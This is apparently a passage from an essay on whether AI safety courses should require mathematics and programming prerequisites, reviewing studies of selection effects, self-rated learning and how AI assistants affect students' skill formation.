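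They included grades in calculus, linear algebra, statistics and software design, and also considered factors such as previous experience and comfort with mathematics.

Students with better grades in the prerequisites did better in machine learning, but the combination of courses that mattered differed between the two sites. Students' overall grade averages, which included non-technical courses, predicted their results at least as well. How recently students had taken the prerequisites made no difference, although teachers and students often believe it does.

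One interpretation is that a good grade in linear algebra partly measures things that help in any course, such as study habits and free time. If so, an admissions officer choosing between two qualified applicants could learn as much from their general record as from their mathematics grades.

The study compared people with better and worse grades in prerequisites, so it doesn't show that students can do without linear algebra. The difference between a B and an A may hardly matter even if knowing no linear algebra would be a serious problem. The finding about recency is more useful for applicants, since it gives little support for rejecting someone only because they took calculus five years ago.

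Yoon (2025), in *Learning Machine Learning*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gave students from different degrees the same test. Ten computer scientists and ten aerospace engineers, none of whom had taken a machine learning course, first took a short mathematics test. They then worked through online tutorials on three topics:

- Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in light of new evidence
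- perceptrons, which are simple artificial neurons
- the steps of a machine learning project

Finally, they answered 15 multiple-choice questions.

The computer science students did better than the aerospace students. Both groups study calculus, probability and linear algebra at Delft, so Yoon emphasises the aerospace students' lack of programming experience in machine learning. That explanation may be right, but the final test involved no programming, and people who choose computer science may also be more interested in the subject.

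Scores in probability and linear algebra correlated more strongly with final results than scores in calculus did. This does not justify dropping calculus from a list of prerequisites. The tutorials covered Bayes' theorem, which is probability, and perceptrons, which use vectors. Yoon paired calculus with the tutorial on machine learning projects, which includes topics that hardly require it, such as splitting data into training and test sets. A tutorial on gradient descent might have given a different result, because a gradient is made up of derivatives.

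The sample is also very small. With 20 people, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77, so two correlations would have to be very far apart for anyone to be confident that one was really stronger.

Comparisons between small groups can produce strange results. *Meeting Student Needs for Multivariate Data Analysis* (2013) describes a class without prerequisites whose instructor compared exam scores by background, in groups of about five. Most differences were minor, but on one midterm, students who had taken linear algebra but not statistics had a median score 10 percentage points below their classmates'. The instructor could see no good reason why knowing linear algebra would lower scores, and in groups this small, one or two students having a bad day could explain the gap.

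### How selection hides the value of preparation

Among graduates of ML Safety Scholars, a 2022 summer course, previous mathematics and machine learning courses didn't predict grades. A selective course can get this result even when preparation matters a lot, so the finding doesn't show that preparation is unimportant.

Suppose that applicants differ only in preparation and motivation, that each adds 15 points to their final mark, and that a quarter of applicants are in each group:

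| | Less motivated | More motivated |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 60 | 75 |
| Prepared | 75 | 90 |

If the course admits everyone, the prepared students average 82.5 and the unprepared 67.5, a gap of 15 points. If it instead rejects applicants who are neither prepared nor motivated, the prepared students still average 82.5, but the unprepared students admitted are all highly motivated and average 75. The gap falls to 7.5 points, although preparation helps each student as much as before.

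Harvard's staff also weighed several qualities together and took only about a quarter of the people who had expressed interest, so anyone admitted with a weak background probably had some other strength. If such a student did well, it would show that the staff had chosen well, but not that most applicants with the same background would have succeeded.

Open courses have the same problem in a milder form, because students select themselves. A nursing student who signs up for a course on building AI systems is probably more comfortable with technology than most nursing students. Some students also drop out, and the ones who struggle most are often missing from the final survey, which makes a course look easier than it was.

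### What students' own ratings measure

Most of these courses relied on students to judge how much they had learned. Ratings of materials, like those BlueDot collected, are even weaker evidence of learning.

Students' self-ratings usually rise after a course, but the increase may not show how much they now know. *We Are AI* (2025) describes a New York University course for people without a technical background. Participants rated their understanding of responsible AI at just over 4 out of 10 before the course and about 6 afterwards. All respondents reported at least a moderate improvement in their understanding of AI, but most still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate. A teacher who saw only the higher ratings might think these people were ready for a course on how alignment methods work.

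A student's standards can also change. Someone who has read a few articles about chatbots might rate their understanding at 6 out of 10. A month later, after learning about reward models and interpretability, they know much more but also realise how much is left to learn, so they choose 6 again. Comparing the two ratings would suggest they had learned nothing.

The University of Texas tried to avoid this by asking participants at the end of the course to rate both their earlier and current skills, using the same standards. Agreement with "I am literate about the technical components of AI" rose by 1.36 points on a five-point scale. A weakness of this method is that people must remember what they used to know, and those who have just spent 14 weeks on a course have a reason to believe it helped.

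*Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a small scale. Students' average self-rating for understanding AI rose from 37.6 to 43.3, but none of the other eight dimensions of AI literacy clearly improved. One of the courses also tested its students, but the first test covered research methods and the second asked about confidence with statistics, so comparing them couldn't establish how much these students had learned.

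Self-ratings are especially unreliable for comparing students with different backgrounds. A philosopher who understands the idea of a reward model might rate themselves 4 out of 5, while an engineer who can train one, but knows how often training fails, might choose 3. If a course reported only average ratings by degree subject, the philosophers would appear to have learned more.

Teacher-marked work avoids some of these problems, but a teacher who knows the students and designed the course may see progress because they expect it. Blind marking, in which the marker doesn't know who wrote an answer or when, guards against this. Shehu classified her own students' work and doesn't mention a second marker. Shibaura's instructors didn't mark reports blind or test students before and after the course, though they acknowledge both gaps and plan stronger checks.

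### A fairer comparison

None of these AI safety courses gave prepared and unprepared students the same test and marked it blind. A university with more applicants than places could do this by filling most of the class as usual, then holding a lottery for the remaining places among applicants who didn't meet the prerequisites. The lottery would stop staff from choosing only the most promising beginners. Everyone would take one test at the start and an equivalent one at the end.

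One class would probably be too small. If the real difference between the groups is half a standard deviation, researchers would need about 64 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Harvard's whole class had 65, so several universities would have to use the same test, or one university would have to repeat it for several years.

The test's content would matter as much as its size. Mathematicians would have an advantage on derivations, and lawyers on questions about regulation, whatever the course had taught them. A better question for both would have students read about an experiment like the one on bioethics answers in the first week of Harvard's course, then suggest other explanations for the result and what to test next.

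Researchers have begun to study whether teaching the missing mathematics helps. Renţea (2025), in *The Role of Mathematics Proficiency in Learning & Teaching ML*, calls the effect of mathematical skills on learning machine learning a research gap. The plan is to add mathematics teaching to a bachelor's course at Delft from the 2025–26 academic year, with tests before and after. Students would probably improve during the course anyway, so the results will be much more informative if some take the same course without the extra mathematics. If the extra teaching helps, a course could admit people who lack the mathematics and teach it to them when they need it.

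## Whether AI assistants reduce the preparation students need

Delft plans to teach students the mathematics they lack, but a course could instead let AI do the mathematics and programming for them. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and prove hard theorems. A philosophy student who has never programmed can ask a coding agent, which writes and runs code, to fine-tune a small model and plot the results. The student can also ask a chatbot to derive the RLHF formula and explain every line.

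In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI for work they couldn't do before. Choudhuri also argues that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to judge it. Experienced developers can often do that, but a beginner may not know what a wrong result looks like.

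### Finishing a task and understanding it

Courses require programming partly so that students can get an experiment to run, but AI assistants have made that reason much weaker. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. The researchers randomly gave each student either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so chatbot users had to write most of the code themselves. Chatbot users who had scored higher on a web programming quiz beforehand built better games. Among agent users, quiz scores didn't predict the quality of the game, and novices' code was as accurate as experts'.

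A course that graded only the finished experiment would have little reason to require programming. Dropping the requirement would also help people who never had the chance to study programming.

But when Balepur and colleagues tested students' understanding by asking what parts of their own code were for and how changing the code would change the game, agent users scored much lower than chatbot users. In both groups, students with better quiz scores understood more, so using the agent had hidden the differences in students' preparation without removing them. Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Agent users did slightly better, but only because they started from better games, and they did worse once the analysis adjusted for that.

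An introductory course should produce understanding. Others don't need a beginner's fine-tuning results, so the reason to assign the experiment is to teach students what such results can and can't establish. The results themselves matter more in a research programme, but students there still have to defend them.

### Experiments on learning with AI

The best-known experiment is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which studied high school mathematics practice with GPT-4. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI but scored 17% worse on a later test, according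 to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints without revealing the answer, solved 127% more practice problems but did no better on the test than students who had practised without AI.

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots worked very well. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning.

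Programmers learning something new had a similar problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone in the AI group finished, while four of the 26 without AI did not. On a 27-point quiz straight afterwards, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower. (The paper gives this as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

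Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, also published the results:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
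| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may have protected the higher-scoring group's learning. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway.

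*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller loss in a larger experiment on fractions. In it, 585 adults worked on 11 problems with or without GPT-5, then had to solve three more alone. Those who had used AI got 71% of the three right, and the others got 77%. Among the AI users, those who said they had mostly asked for answers got 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints got 76%. Participants had little reason to learn, because their pay didn't depend on their answers and the researchers removed the assistant without warning.

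Two other experiments found that AI helped. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to read and write about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later, although the later difference could be due to chance. AI users broke the rules of the first test more often, which may explain about a fifth of the initial gain. No one broke the rules in the second session.

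Most of these students used ChatGPT to explain things. About six had it do the work for them, and graders rated their essays far above those of students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote alone, this advantage had disappeared. Six students are too few to prove much, but Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same tool. In four of those experiments, steering learners away from ready-made answers raised their later test scores.

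The largest trial is also the most relevant to prerequisites, because its classes included probability, statistics, optimization and machine learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,200 students from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, such as tutors that asked questions before giving answers, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got them first. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. Students' satisfaction did not change, so course evaluations would not have shown the improvement.

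An instructor could build a similar tutor to teach gradient descent or logarithms to students who haven't learned them. The trial makes this more plausible, but its students had presumably met the usual entry requirements for their classes. A chatbot that helps a statistics student revise may not be enough for someone who last studied mathematics at 16. Li and colleagues also couldn't tell which designs worked best.

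Many of these experiments used older models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Supporters of lower requirements can reply that today's agents make fewer mistakes, so students have fewer to catch. That's a good point about the finished work, but a better agent also leaves students less to do themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant they tested, because agents require less thought from the user.

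### Errors that a working program can hide

Suppose a student asks an agent to make a model less sycophantic and measure the result. The agent fine-tunes the model on 500 questions, then tests it on 100 of the same questions. The share of sycophantic answers falls from 40% to 5%, but on new questions it would have fallen only to 35%. The code runs without errors, and a student could read every line without seeing a problem. To catch the mistake, the student has to know why a model can do well on its training examples and badly elsewhere.

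This takes very little programming, because a student who understands the difference between empirical and population loss can ask the agent whether any test questions appeared in the training data.

Derivations need checking too. Suppose a chatbot tells the student that the best model under the RLHF objective is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(β · r(y))

This formula is correct in papers where a larger β means a weaker penalty, but wrong if β multiplies the penalty, as it does in the usual objective. At β = 2, it gives an 89% chance of praise for the flawed proof in the earlier example, instead of 17%. A student can catch the mistake without redoing the derivation by considering a very large β, which should keep the model close to the original but in this formula puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring answer.

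Checking a formula takes less mathematics than deriving it, but the student must still be able to read it and know what effect β should have. Even a correct proof can mislead a student who doesn't check its assumptions. For instance, an AI system's proof that policy iteration works wouldn't apply to a large neural network.

Practice in writing code may help people find errors, even if AI will write most of their code later. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short program alone and another with a chatbot, then planted errors in both. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and took 20% less time. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the gap between the groups with and without AI was largest on debugging questions. The group without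 AI had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them, which probably taught them what to look for.

These differences are modest and involve small programs, so they don't justify requiring a year of computer science. They do support having students write and debug one small experiment by hand before they delegate the next one to an AI assistant. Brown University's *Syllabus and Policies*, for a course on building software with agents, says people need some programming expertise to do this well, but calls the nature of that expertise "unclear".

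AI safety students have a further reason to learn to check an AI agent's results, because many of them want to supervise AI systems or write rules for people who do. A student who accepts results because they look right makes the mistake that scalable oversight research is meant to prevent.

### What courses have done

Harvard's course raised its expectations of students and kept the same prerequisites. In autumn 2025, Barak told students that they were "allowed and encouraged" to use generative AI as much as they could, including for assignments and projects, and that projects would have to be more ambitious than in past years. A student with no background might have managed the earlier assignments by using an AI agent, but the 2025 course required more.

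*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* describes the staff's search for assignments that were hard to do but easy to check, such as recreating the main graph from a paper. A coding agent can often do that if the paper's code is public. It reports that requiring a "meaningful spin-off" forced students to go a bit further than running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on existing code. The head teaching fellow thought this worked decently in 2025 but that AI might later make it too easy. Agents have improved a lot since then. An instructor could now ask students to predict the result of their extension before running it and explain any errors in the prediction afterwards.

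Other courses allow AI for most work but test students without it. At UMass, Niekum permits AI for everything except frequent short in-class quizzes, which count for 20% of the grade. Students who haven't relied too much on AI for assignments should be able to pass the quizzes without studying. The course still recommends graduate machine learning, so Niekum hasn't treated AI as a substitute for preparation.

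UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) had students "vibe-code" deep learning from scratch in their first class, describing what they wanted and letting AI write the code. The term ended with a closed-book quiz worth 25% of the grade. MIT's *Course policy on the use of GAI in homework and project*, for a course outside AI safety, similarly combines AI use on nearly all assignments with exams in which students show what they understand without it.

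These rules fit the experiments well because they let students finish more work while checking that they learned from it. Frequent quizzes also help students find gaps early, whereas a quiz in the last week leaves little time to fill them.

Law students in a course on AI governance at Stanford could use AI for their research papers if they disclosed how. Any hallucination in the paper meant a failing grade. That rule gave students a strong reason to check every citation, which lawyers know how to do. The rule would be harder to apply to an experiment, where a false conclusion may rest on real data and working code.

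Beginners can miss errors in a chatbot's explanations. Most of the participants BlueDot Impact interviewed in 2024 had asked chatbots to explain difficult papers in simpler language. Some of the explanations were wrong, especially when people hadn't uploaded the paper, and they found out only in the discussion session, which someone studying alone would not have had. Today's chatbots probably make such mistakes less often, but that also gives readers less reason to look for them.

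### Entry tests when applicants have agents

Coding agents also make it harder to test applicants at home. For Harvard's entry test, applicants had to replicate a published result, which an agent can now largely do for them. Forbidding AI may not help much. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite stricter instructions.

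Supervised tests seem to work better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice website, and checked which of them reached two major contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns suggest that people who use AI alongside practice can reach these contests, while those who use it instead of practice are screened out. The study wasn't randomised, and an introductory course doesn't need elite programmers, but the course could supervise its own tests in the same way.

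A course could let applicants use any AI for a replication at home, then have each applicant spend ten minutes explaining to a teaching assistant what result would have changed their mind. Interviewing the 274 people who filled in Harvard's interest form would take about 46 hours. A course with less staff time could ask the same question in a short, supervised written test.
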